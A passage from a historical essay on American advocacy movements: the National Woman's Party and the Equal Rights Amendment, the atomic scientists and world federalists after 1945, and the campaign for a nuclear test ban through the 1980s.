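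Paul also worked internationally. She founded the World Woman's Party in 1938 and helped get language on women's equality into the United Nations Charter in 1945, according to the Alice Paul Institute's *National Woman's Party*.

### A commission the party did not want

Taylor credits the party with three contributions to 1960s feminism. The first is its crucial role in establishing the President's Commission on the Status of Women, which John F. Kennedy created in December 1961. In Harrison's very different account, the commission's main architect was one of the party's chief opponents.

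Esther Peterson, a union lobbyist, helped remove the Equal Rights Amendment from the Democratic platform in 1960. Emma Guffey Miller, chairman of the National Woman's Party, then asked Kennedy to endorse the amendment. His reply promised "full equality" but didn't mention the amendment, so Miller added it in pen. A friend at Democratic headquarters had the altered letter typed on campaign letterhead and signed, presumably by machine. Kennedy's staff let the letter stand because they did not want to make the confusion public.

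Peterson, whom Kennedy put in charge of the Women's Bureau, was furious. She told the White House that a commission would replace the "troublesome and futile agitation" over the amendment with constructive proposals. Only one of its 26 members, the lawyer Marguerite Rawalt, was certain to support the amendment, and Peterson kept Miller off the commission. Congress then put off acting on the amendment until the commission reported. In 1963 the commission recommended that women seek equality through court rulings under the existing Fourteenth Amendment.

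The party therefore influenced the commission mainly by being a nuisance. Harrison shows that the party's rivals first proposed a federal equal pay law in 1945 largely to draw attention away from the amendment. Congress passed one in 1963. The party was small, but its uncompromising demand had given its opponents a reason to offer something more moderate. But Peterson also wanted to improve women's lives, and the party had little control over what she offered.

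Though neither side had planned it, the commission led states to set up commissions of their own, whose members began meeting every year in Washington. The 1964 meeting drew 83 delegates from 31 states, and the 1965 meeting drew more than 400 people from 44.

### One word in the Civil Rights Act

The party has a much better claim to credit for the word "sex" in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment. Kennedy's bill covered race, colour, religion and national origin. In December 1963 the party's council resolved to get the word added, and its lobbyists looked for a sponsor in the House of Representatives.

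The party had done this before, in 1956, when an active member in California persuaded her congressman to propose adding sex to a bill for a civil rights commission. The House agreed by 115 to 83, but the bill went no further that year. In 1964 the party won over Martha Griffiths, a Michigan Democrat, and Howard Smith, a Virginia segregationist who had sponsored the Equal Rights Amendment since 1943. Griffiths let Smith introduce the change because she thought his name would bring at least a hundred southern votes.

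Smith did so on Saturday 8 February, joking about women who could not find husbands. The House approved the change by 168 to 133. Many writers have since described his proposal as a prank, or as an attempt to defeat the bill by adding something objectionable to it.

Freeman tests that story against the other votes. Earlier that week, another southern opponent of the bill had tried to add sex to several other parts of it, and lost by 115 to 43 and 112 to 26 in the votes that were counted. On the same Saturday, the House also refused to add age to Title VII. If Smith's supporters had only wanted to clutter the bill, these proposals should have done about as well as his. Dozens of members seem to have turned up just to vote on adding sex to Title VII. On the Monday, the House passed the whole bill by 290 to 130. Freeman concludes that the deciding votes came from Republicans who supported both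 women's equality and civil rights. Forty years of lobbying had apparently won majority support for the principle, though not the two-thirds of Congress needed for the amendment.

This shows that the change was more than an attempt to wreck the bill, but not how many votes the party itself had won. The House did not record how individual members voted, and the claim about Republicans rests partly on what Griffiths remembered fifteen years later. Smith's motives were mixed. According to Harrison, he and several party members would have been satisfied if the change had killed the bill.

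Other people also did much of the work. Without the civil rights movement there would have been no bill to amend. A federation of business and professional women with 150,000 members pressured the Senate Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, who wanted the word "sex" removed. Pauli Murray, a black lawyer, wrote a widely circulated memorandum arguing that black women needed protection from both race and sex discrimination. The party's contribution was to have a proposal, a sponsor and years of contacts in Congress ready when other people created an opportunity to change the law.

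### The founding of NOW

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency responsible for Title VII, took little interest in its ban on sex discrimination. The agency's executive director called the provision a "fluke", and employers were allowed to keep advertising jobs separately for men and women. In June 1966, members of the state commissions on women met in Washington and tried to pass a resolution of protest, but officials told them that a government conference could not criticise the government. At lunch, about fifteen of them planned a new organisation, and the writer Betty Friedan wrote its name, the National Organization for Women (NOW), on a napkin.

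Taylor counts four members of the National Woman's Party among the ten people who signed NOW's founding statement. That is a high proportion for such a small group, but it doesn't show that the party was responsible for NOW, because most of the founders knew one another through the presidential and state commissions. Rawalt, who became NOW's lawyer, belonged to the party but had also led the business women's federation and sat on Kennedy's commission, so any of these networks might account for her role in NOW.

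The National Organization for Women (NOW) did not support the Equal Rights Amendment at first. When the party asked for an endorsement, NOW replied that the Constitution already guaranteed equality if courts read it properly. A party member then organised NOW's Washington branch and won its support for the amendment. NOW's national conference also endorsed it in 1967, by 82 votes to 3. One NOW member thanked Alice Paul for "your patient years of striving while most of the nation's women were asleep."

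The party had supplied the legal provision that NOW wanted enforced, but most of the network behind NOW came from the party's opponents. The movement had survived the 1950s in these two rival camps, and Taylor gives most of the credit to the party. According to Kaftan's *The Turkish Women's Movement in Abeyance* (2020), Paul Bagguley objects that Taylor concentrates too narrowly on formal organisations. The commissions support his objection, since their members became a movement through conferences and personal contacts.

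### What staying small cost

Paul's control caused serious disputes. In 1947 and again in 1953, members fought over whether to recruit more widely. A letter that circulated in 1947 accused Paul of treating her own circle as an elite and everyone else as "the commonfolk". The leaders won, and some members left as a result of the disputes. Freeman, drawing on Rupp and Taylor's *Survival in the Doldrums* (1987), writes that the ageing members refused to hand over leadership even when they could no longer publish their journal.

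The party also kept out or put off many women who might have joined. It offered little to factory workers, whose protective labour laws it wanted to abolish. In 1967 a former chairman joined a lawsuit against one such law in Ohio, according to Draper and Diamond, socialist writers hostile to the party. Its record on race was worse. Paul often expressed racist views, and the party told southern politicians that white women should not have fewer rights than black men. Its resolution on the 1964 bill complained that the bill did not protect "a White Woman". Black women's organisations were divided over the amendment, but they had good reason to distrust the people promoting it.

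It is harder to say which opportunities the party missed because it was small. Traci Sawyers and David Meyer's "Missed Opportunities" (1999) is about the American women's movement of the 1980s, so it is not direct evidence about the party. But Kaftan reports their argument that a political system can be open on some issues and closed on others, and this describes Congress in 1950 quite well. Senators were willing to vote for equality, but the party had too few supporters in their states to make them drop Hayden's clause. More members might not have helped, since Harrison thinks most Americans then wanted women at home.

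The evidence is clearer for the years after 1964. The party could get the word "sex" into the Civil Rights Act but could not make the government enforce it. The National Organization for Women (NOW) had 1,200 members a year after its founding, along with good lawyers and friends in the press. It picketed the offices of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in five cities and sued the agency, which banned separate job advertisements for men and women in August 1968.

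Harrison concludes that all-or-nothing demands achieve nothing when no strong movement supports them, while modest ones often succeed. This is true of the amendment itself before 1970, but it is too harsh on the party. Its demand for the amendment helped produce both the commission and the equal pay bill, and it accepted a smaller gain in 1964 when it saw a chance.

### The amendment after 1970

The amendment needed a mass movement after all. Griffiths forced it out of a hostile House committee in 1970, and Congress approved it in March 1972, leaving 38 states to ratify it. Opponents, led by the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, argued that women would lose legal protections and face military conscription. Only 35 states had ratified the amendment when the extended deadline passed in 1982.

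Three more states ratified the Equal Rights Amendment between 2017 and 2020, but several of the original 35 had by then voted to withdraw their ratifications. In January 2025 President Biden declared the amendment part of the Constitution, but the national archivist did not publish it. The National Woman's Party had stopped lobbying in 1997 to run its house as a museum, and it dissolved in 2020, the year Virginia became the 38th state to ratify.

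## Atomic scientists and world federalists, 1945 to 1957

The scientists who built the atomic bomb wanted an international body to control atomic energy, and the world federalists who campaigned alongside them wanted a world government. Neither group came as close to its goal as the National Woman's Party, whose amendment Congress approved. Neither demand had any prospect of success by 1950, but the two groups fared very differently afterwards.

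### What the scientists wanted

Leading scientists doubted from the start that the United States could keep the bomb to itself. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the government's wartime research, predicted that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. They argued that only agreements between countries could prevent an arms race with much bigger bombs. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* traces the later plans for international control to this argument.

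After Hiroshima, scientists took this case to the public. Veterans of the bomb project formed what became the Federation of American Scientists, and in December 1945 a group in Chicago started the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Albert Einstein led a committee to educate the public and said in 1946, as Meyer recounts, that "to the village square we must carry the facts of atomic energy."

The scientists' lobbying helped defeat a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic research. In August 1946 President Truman signed a law that put a civilian commission in charge instead. But the law restricted the sharing of atomic information with other countries, even Britain, which made the scientists' larger aim harder to reach.

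### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants to work out how international control might operate. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, chaired the group. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer did most to shape its ideas, and the other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. They expected only to list options, but after seven weeks they agreed on a single plan.

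*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an international authority that would carry out all the dangerous work itself. Acheson's committee saw little hope in the alternative, a treaty banning atomic weapons and policed by inspectors. If countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out what each one was for, but if only the authority could lawfully run them, any other plant would be a clear sign of cheating.

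The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable country one year of a five-year bomb programme. The report left open when the Americans would stop making bombs.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present the American plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of the report. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, his one major change was to call for fixed penalties that no country could veto. The consultants had said nothing about punishment because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, also promised that the United States would give up its bombs, but only after the control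 system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first. An American government summary in an archive kept by ICAAD, a human rights group, describes a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require all stocks to be destroyed within three months of ratification, while keeping the veto. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories while only the Americans had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone had shown that inspection worked.

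Baruch would not bargain. Time's *Atomic Age: The Inflexibles* complained that he treated the slightest suggested change as an outrage. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed his proposals ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The New York Herald Tribune's report, which appears in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, called this "a historic agreement on major principles". But the plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The commission stopped work in July 1949, and a month later the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

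### Could a better plan have succeeded?

Soviet officials said the plan would preserve American dominance. A New Zealand government report held by the National Library of New Zealand records their complaint that the United States could always count on a majority of votes in the new authority. They had a point, and Baruch's stand on the veto made their case easier to argue. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who study international control of AI usually treat the plan as a warning, although some still want to revive the Acheson-Lilienthal approach.

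But a more tactful proposal would probably have failed too. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes late-1946 cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. That October, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that his country looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. Within a month Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, while his bomb programme continued. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

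Within months of Hiroshima, the public was alarmed and the scientists had a detailed proposal ready. This put two of Kingdon's three streams, problem and policy, in place. The third, politics, would have required political will in both the American and Soviet governments, and campaigners could not reach the Soviet government at all.

### The rise of the United World Federalists

World federalists thought controlling one weapon was not enough, because countries that could still go to war would always find other weapons. They wanted to turn the United Nations into a federal government with its own laws, courts and police, but powers limited to preventing war. In February 1947 five American groups merged to form the United World Federalists. The group's first president was Cord Meyer, a 26-year-old former marine who had lost an eye in the battle for Guam.

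World federation was popular. Yoder's *The United World Federalists* cites a 1946 Gallup poll in which 52 per cent of Americans favoured replacing national armed forces with an international police force and 24 per cent were opposed. In 1948 Connecticut voters endorsed the federalists' position by 130,548 to 11,467. By then a single lobbyist, the North Carolina lawyer Robert Lee Humber, had persuaded sixteen state legislatures to pass resolutions in favour of world federation. PeaceVoice's *The U.S. Campaign for Democratic World Federation* (2022) puts the eventual number at 23, while Wofford, who had worked for a world constitution as a student, says it was more than half of the 48 states.

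In June 1949, eight thousand people came to Madison Square Garden to support a resolution in Congress that would have made world federation an aim of American foreign policy. Pointer counts 111 sponsors in the House, including John F. Kennedy, and 21 in the Senate.

Much of this support was shallow. State legislators could vote for a resolution without spending money or giving up any power, and they could withdraw it just as easily.

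### "No other choice"

The federalists' main argument was that the only alternative to world government was atomic war. Vernon Nash, a vice-president of the organisation, wrote in 1947 that there was "no other choice possible". In November 1948 he told Harvard students that if the world could avoid war for three years, it would have a working world government by then, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Three Year Truce Gives Permanent Peace* (1948). By late 1951 American soldiers were fighting in Korea, and Cord Meyer had left to join the CIA.

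This argument had helped the federalists recruit after Hiroshima, but it made smaller steps hard to defend. The organisation officially supported the United Nations, but Cord Meyer endorsed a book arguing that the UN was a step in the wrong direction. Critics such as the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr replied that the need for a world government did not make one possible. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. thought that even American unity owed less to the Constitution than to the Civil War.

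The argument also became less convincing over time, because each year without either world government or atomic war suggested that a third outcome was possible. By 1964 the head of one chapter admitted that many members had once thought world government was imminent, and that their ideology had changed with age.

### Resolutions withdrawn

In 1950 veterans' and patriotic societies told a Senate committee that the United World Federalists were subversive. The charge was odd, because the Soviet government opposed world government and Moscow radio had called Cord Meyer "the fig leaf of American imperialism". But it worked, and state legislatures began to withdraw their resolutions. In 1951 Maryland repealed the two it had passed in 1943 and 1949. A draft of the repeal in Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 1951* (1951) warned that a world government would take over all gold reserves and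 regulate members' currencies.

The federalists responded by insisting that they were loyal. Alan Cranston, who succeeded Cord Meyer as president, said that communists could not join. When the organisation staged a play about world government in Hagerstown, Maryland, an American Legion official challenged Norman Cousins, the magazine editor who succeeded Cranston, over a speech he had given at a meeting of a communist front. Cousins replied that he had gone at the State Department's request to argue against communism, and had needed a police escort to leave. National news coverage of the incident focused on the federalists' loyalty and largely ignored the play.

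The organisation also weakened its demand. At its first assembly it had rejected anyone who wanted to leave the Soviet Union out of a world federation. In 1951 it agreed to accept a partial federation if the Soviet Union would not or could not join.

Yoder's figures show when the members left.

| Year | Members | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 18,000 | Five groups merge |
| 1949 | 45,000 | Resolution in Congress |
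| 1951 | About 40,000 | Korean War; states withdraw their resolutions |
| 1956 | 17,000 | Annual income has fallen from over $180,000 in 1951 to about $65,000 |
| Around 1970 | About 20,000 | New name, World Federalists of the United States of America |

Politicians abandoned the cause before the organisation's members did. The organisation kept most of its members through the first year of the Korean War, then lost more than half of them over the next five years.

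Yoder blames the federalists' timidity. He argues that by competing to prove their patriotism, they accepted the nationalism they had set out to oppose. Cousins later agreed that the organisation "was strongest when its message was purest". The timing fits this explanation, but the war, the accusations and the weaker demand all came within about two years, so their effects cannot be separated using the membership figures. Groups with purer messages also did badly. Culture-of-peace.info quotes the historian Lawrence Wittner's description of pacifists during the Korean War as "talking to themselves".

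### How the scientists' network survived

The Federation of American Scientists also shrank, and anti-communism hurt scientists too. In 1954 the government took away Oppenheimer's security clearance. The federation still had work to do when international control was out of reach. It explained atomic policy to Congress and the press, argued against excessive secrecy and defended scientists accused of disloyalty. The Bulletin, a separate organisation, gave scientists a place to debate these questions. In 1947 it introduced the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close its editors think the world is to catastrophe.

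Contacts with Soviet scientists took longer. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, which Einstein had signed shortly before his death, asking scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first meeting, held two years later in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The 22 participants came from ten countries and included Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor. One of the three Soviet scientists was Skobeltsyn, who had worried in 1946 about his country's position on verification.

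Participants in the first Pugwash conference spoke for themselves and met in private, so they could discuss ideas that their governments had not accepted. Western scientists had kept their organisations going, but such a meeting would hardly have been possible while Stalin was alive. The conferences continued, and some of the scientists later helped work out how to verify a nuclear test ban.

In *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, Wittner credits the manifesto with helping to start the worldwide protests of the late 1950s and with inspiring Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign policy thirty years later. He may be giving it too much credit, since fear of radioactive fallout was growing at the same time and would probably have caused protests without the manifesto. Whether or not the public had heard of the conferences, they kept scientists from both sides talking.

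### The demand and the network

The demand for international control failed. The closest thing to such control is the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in the same month as the first Pugwash meeting. It inspects civilian nuclear plants but does not own the world's uranium or prevent the nuclear powers from making bombs. The plan's advocates remained useful because governments that had rejected it still needed to understand nuclear weapons.

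The United World Federalists also survived, and their successor, Citizens for Global Solutions, still exists. Even in 1956 they had far more members than the National Woman's Party. But officials had little reason to consult them once world government was no longer under consideration. Some federalists had more influence in other organisations. In 1957, Cousins helped found SANE, which campaigned against nuclear testing. From 1963 to 1965, SANE and the United World Federalists discussed merging but could not agree on terms. A member of both complained that the federalists almost always stopped short of criticising the government.

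The two cases show that a network can outlive its main demand, but not how often this happens or whether narrowing the demand was the reason. The scientists gave up their largest demand, took on a narrower, technical role, and survived as a network. But they also had rare knowledge, secure careers and colleagues abroad, which the federalists could not have acquired by asking for less. When the federalists did ask for less in 1951, they went on losing members. The cases were not independent either, since Einstein supported both groups and both faced the same Cold War.

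The federalists are better evidence that persistence is not enough. They had committed members, an office in Washington and, from 1958, a book-length plan by the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn for rewriting the UN Charter. If governments had ever wanted a world federation, historians would probably now describe the organisation as an abeyance structure that had kept the idea alive. Instead, decades later, Connecticut's House of Representatives voted to withdraw the state's 1949 request for a constitutional convention on joining a world government. Hartford Business Journal's *State House unanimously agrees* reports that the vote was 145 to 0 and that one member admitted he had not known the request existed.

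## The campaign for a nuclear test ban, 1954 to today

Campaigners against nuclear tests asked for much less than the world federalists and got much more, although it took them decades. A voluntary halt to testing began in 1958 and collapsed in 1961. A treaty signed in 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground. In 1999 the US Senate rejected a treaty banning all tests. That treaty is still not in force, but North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century.

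### Castle Bravo and the founding of SANE

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected a force of about 6 megatons and got 15, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Within weeks, Indian Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to testing, and more than 30 million Japanese people eventually signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

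The 1954 Bravo test focused attention on nuclear testing, but Americans took three years to build a campaign around it. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests and lost heavily. In 1957, staff from small American peace organisations set up two new groups. The Committee for Nonviolent Action was a handful of pacifists who sailed into the Pacific test zone and blockaded missile sites. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, was supposed to lobby politicians and educate the public, with only a little local organising.

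Kleidman, in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, explains that the older groups were sustaining organisations, which are often poorly equipped to absorb a rush of volunteers. SANE was not designed for one either, but local activists responded to its early publicity by forming 175 chapters, which largely ran themselves and soon had a major say in national policy. SANE never had more than 12 paid staff, and its annual budget never exceeded $760,000 in 1984 dollars. Kleidman estimates that it had 4,000 to 7,000 active volunteers in one passage and 3,000 to 4,000 in another.

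### Strontium-90 in milk and teeth

The campaign had an advantage over the federalists because scientists could measure the harm it opposed. A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms into lighter ones, including strontium-90, which takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. Large explosions in the atmosphere carried it so high that it came down over months or years, far from the test site. Because strontium behaves chemically like calcium, it passed from grass to cows, into their milk, and then into children's growing bones, where its radiation could cause cancer.

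Scientists agreed on this much but argued about the danger. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested the American weapons, replied that fallout added little to the radiation people already received from rocks and cosmic rays. The chemist Linus Pauling and other critics multiplied a tiny risk to each person by the world's population and estimated many thousands of deaths and birth defects. Both claims could be true, because a risk too small for any one family to notice can still kill many people.

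In St. Louis, a group of scientists and residents called the Committee for Nuclear Information decided to measure how much strontium children had absorbed. Baby teeth take up most of their strontium as they form, before birth and in the first year of life, and children shed them from about age six. Teeth shed in 1959 had therefore formed in the early 1950s, when there was much less fallout. The survey's booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*, told parents that these teeth were an "irreplaceable source of scientific information", because throwing them away would destroy the only baseline.

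Parents sent each tooth with a card giving the child's date of birth, where the mother had lived during pregnancy and how she had fed the baby. Researchers grouped the teeth by year of birth and tested them in batches, because a single tooth contained too little strontium to measure well. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the committee built the laboratory with grants from the federal Public Health Service. Its radiation counter sat behind steel plates cut from a First World War battleship, since steel made before 1945 contains no fallout. Louise Reiss, the doctor who ran the survey, recruited scores of women to catalogue the teeth and organise collections in schools. Churches, dentists and scout groups also helped, and Alvarez and Mangano (2022) give a final total of 320,000 teeth.

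Louise Reiss published the first results in 1961, which showed strontium-90 rising in children born in the early 1950s. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports a later and more famous result, that the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as a child born in 1950. But those children did not lose their baby teeth until about 1969, so this figure cannot have helped to win the 1963 treaty. Senators did hear the earlier results in 1963 from Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University in St. Louis.

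Alvarez and Mangano think the survey played an important role in the treaty's ratification, but the Senate approved the treaty by such a wide margin that the survey probably did not decide the vote. The teeth also showed only that children had absorbed strontium, not that it had made them ill. The survey mattered more because it gave the public evidence that did not come from the Atomic Energy Commission, and because thousands of families had helped to collect it. The committee took no official position on testing, which made it harder for opponents to dismiss its figures as propaganda.

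### The moratorium and the problem of cheating

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop. President Eisenhower faced pressure from opinion abroad to do the same, but his advisers disagreed about whether anyone could detect secret Soviet tests, so he proposed asking scientists. Delegations from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva that July and August as the Conference of Experts. They agreed that about 170 monitoring posts on land and ten ships could detect and identify most explosions of 5 kilotons or more, about a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Eisenhower then offered to suspend testing while diplomats negotiated a treaty, and by early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped.

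The experts' agreement soon broke down. An explosion in the air releases radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away, but an underground explosion may leave no sign except a tremor that resembles a small earthquake. In 1958 the experts had good data from only one underground test. Further American tests that October produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, and the Americans concluded that the same network could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. In 1959 American physicists calculated that a country could also muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity. This technique, called decoupling, could in theory make an explosion appear as much as 300 times smaller.

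Only on-site inspectors could settle the doubtful cases, and the Soviet government suspected that inspectors would be spies. Verification had also divided the two governments over the Baruch Plan, but now they were arguing about how many visits to allow each year. Opponents of a ban, such as the physicist Edward Teller, had a serious case, because a country that kept its promise could fall behind one that cheated, and the calculations suggested that cheating was possible.

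The moratorium lasted almost three years without a treaty. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, and a summit that might have produced an agreement collapsed. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began testing again, and the United States resumed underground tests two weeks later. That October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever, and the following April the United States resumed atmospheric tests. The Soviet government had evidently prepared for a long series while its diplomats were still negotiating, so the end of the moratorium seemed to prove the sceptics right about unverified promises.

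### SANE's purge

SANE had already damaged itself by then. On 19 May 1960 it held a rally for about 17,000 people in New York's Madison Square Garden. Shortly beforehand, Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut, who was investigating communist influence, had summoned the rally's main organiser, Henry Abrams. Abrams refused to say whether he was a communist. Norman Cousins, SANE's co-chairman, asked him privately, got no answer and dismissed him. Dodd then publicly called on SANE to purge itself. Its board declared that communists were not welcome and required every chapter to apply for a charter.

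Many volunteers thought the leaders had capitulated. Pauling withdrew his sponsorship, and many chapters around New York left rather than accept the new rules. Kleidman reports that some who resigned gave up peace work altogether, often to join the civil rights movement. Cousins had seen the United World Federalists try to prove their loyalty in the early 1950s, and he repeated the approach with similar results. He had reason to worry, since SANE's influence depended on respectable sponsors and access to senators, and it could have lost both through an association with communism. But the purge didn't end the accusations, and it drove out some of the group's most energetic members.

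Women Strike for Peace handled the same threat differently. It began with a one-day protest on 1 November 1961, which organisers claimed drew 50,000 women in 60 cities. The group kept no membership lists. When a congressional committee summoned its leaders in December 1962, supporters filled the hearing room with babies and flowers. The leaders refused to bar anyone from joining, and newspapers made fun of the congressmen. The refusal did not ruin the group, though Cousins had feared that a similar refusal would ruin SANE. But fear of communism had eased by 1962, so this was not a fair test of the two approaches.

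### Explaining the treaty of 1963

By late 1962 the two governments were deadlocked over how many inspections to allow. Kennedy wanted at least seven or eight a year, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. Scientists at a Pugwash conference suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, but these did not resolve the disagreement. In April 1963 Cousins visited Khrushchev with Kennedy's approval and learned that Khrushchev felt misled about how many inspections the Americans would accept. Cousins advised Kennedy to make a fresh start. That June, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy praised the Soviet people's achievements and announced new talks in Moscow.

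The negotiators needed less than two weeks because they left out underground tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where countries could detect violations without entering each other's territory. The three governments signed it on 5 August, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19 on 24 September.

Historians disagree about how much the campaigners contributed to the test ban. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against nuclear weapons, thinks public pressure pushed reluctant governments first into the moratorium and then into the treaty. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave much of the credit to SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling. Such testimony is unusual. Meyer points out that officials rarely admit that protest influenced their decisions on national security, so he suggests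 looking for policy changes that are hard to explain without a movement.

The treaty's terms partly meet that test. It banned the explosions that put strontium in milk and allowed the rest, as one would expect if governments were responding to fear of fallout. But governments that simply wanted to avoid inspections would have chosen the same terms. The timing fits Wittner's account less well, since SANE was weaker in 1963 than before the purge. Public support for the treaty reached about 80 per cent by September 1963, after Kennedy, with Cousins's help, had encouraged a citizens' committee to campaign for it. By then the White House was mobilising public support at least as much as it was facing public pressure.

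The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 explains the timing better. Kennedy and Khrushchev had come close to nuclear war, and both wanted to show they could reach an agreement. But the idea of a limited ban was older. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and the Americans and British had put forward a draft treaty in August 1962. The Soviet Union rejected both. Even after the crisis, the talks made little progress for several months.

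The historian Marc Trachtenberg gives protest little part in bringing about the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), he treats the treaty as part of a wider settlement over Germany, in which the United States would keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would stop threatening West Berlin. The superpowers had other reasons to sign. Both had just completed large series of atmospheric tests, and both wanted to hold back China, which had not yet exploded a bomb. The treaty also did little to limit their own weapons development, because it still allowed underground tests.

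Strategic interest and the missile crisis probably explain why the two governments signed in the summer of 1963, but they explain less well why the governments had spent five years negotiating about tests rather than some other way of easing tension. Fear of fallout had put testing on the agenda after 1954, and campaigners kept it there after the moratorium collapsed. In Kingdon's terms, campaigners drew attention to the problem and scientists supplied a workable proposal, while the political will came mainly from events that neither group controlled. Wittner's case is therefore stronger for the moratorium than for the treaty, though no single campaign can be shown to have been decisive in either.

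### The price of a partial victory

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the American armed forces, supported the treaty on condition that the government kept its weapons laboratories strong, stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests and carried out a vigorous programme of underground tests. Kennedy agreed. From 1964 to 1970 the United States averaged about 45 tests a year, almost twice its rate between 1951 and 1958, though well below the record 96 in 1962. About two-thirds of its 1,030 tests came after 1963.

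The public stopped worrying because the fallout declined. France and China, which had not signed the treaty, kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but on a much smaller scale than the superpowers had. The treaty benefited public health, and Alvarez and Mangano call it the first global environmental agreement. They point out that it did nothing to slow the build-up of nuclear weapons, which many of SANE's supporters had hoped a test ban would do.

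SANE shrank quickly after the treaty. It had always relied on small donations, and Kleidman reports that these stopped almost completely. A few paid staff and a handful of chapters kept the organisation alive, and they later joined the liberal wing of the movement against the Vietnam War. The purge of 1960 had already weakened SANE, and the antiwar movement would certainly have competed for its members. But American combat troops did not land in Vietnam until March 1965, well after the donations stopped. This sequence fits Meyer's account of decline, in which a concession makes protest seem less necessary, better than Downs's, in which people get bored or discouraged.

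Some of SANE's local chapters could carry on when the national office was in trouble because they had chosen their own leaders and programmes. Kleidman compares the group with the Emergency Peace Campaign of 1936 and 1937, which tried to keep the United States out of another war. That campaign had a staff of 200 and almost $2 million a year in 1984 dollars, mainly from wealthy Quakers. It claimed nearly 1,700 local chapters, but most consisted of one or two people carrying out plans made at headquarters, and all of them closed when the national office did. SANE survived until 1987, when it merged with the nuclear freeze campaign.

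SANE could hardly have rejected the treaty, which ended a danger the group had spent six years publicising. Campaigners could also cite its preamble, where the three governments said they wanted to end all nuclear tests for all time. They repeated this aim in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021) describes how those countries judged whether the nuclear powers were meeting their own obligations by whether they agreed to a complete test ban. Because of this dispute, most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences over twenty years failed or achieved nothing. Diplomats thus kept pressing for a complete ban while few people were marching for one.

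### Seismographs near the Soviet test site

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the agreement was still stuck in the Senate during the Reagan years because of arguments over Soviet cheating. These arguments arose partly because tremors travel more efficiently through the hard rock of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than through the rock of Nevada, so an analyst who ignored the difference would overestimate the size of Soviet bombs.

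In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing partly that nobody could verify a ban. The following May the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. By July American seismologists were setting up instruments at three places within about 200 kilometres of the Soviet test site. Under the agreement, Soviet scientists would be able to help run similar stations around the American site in Nevada.

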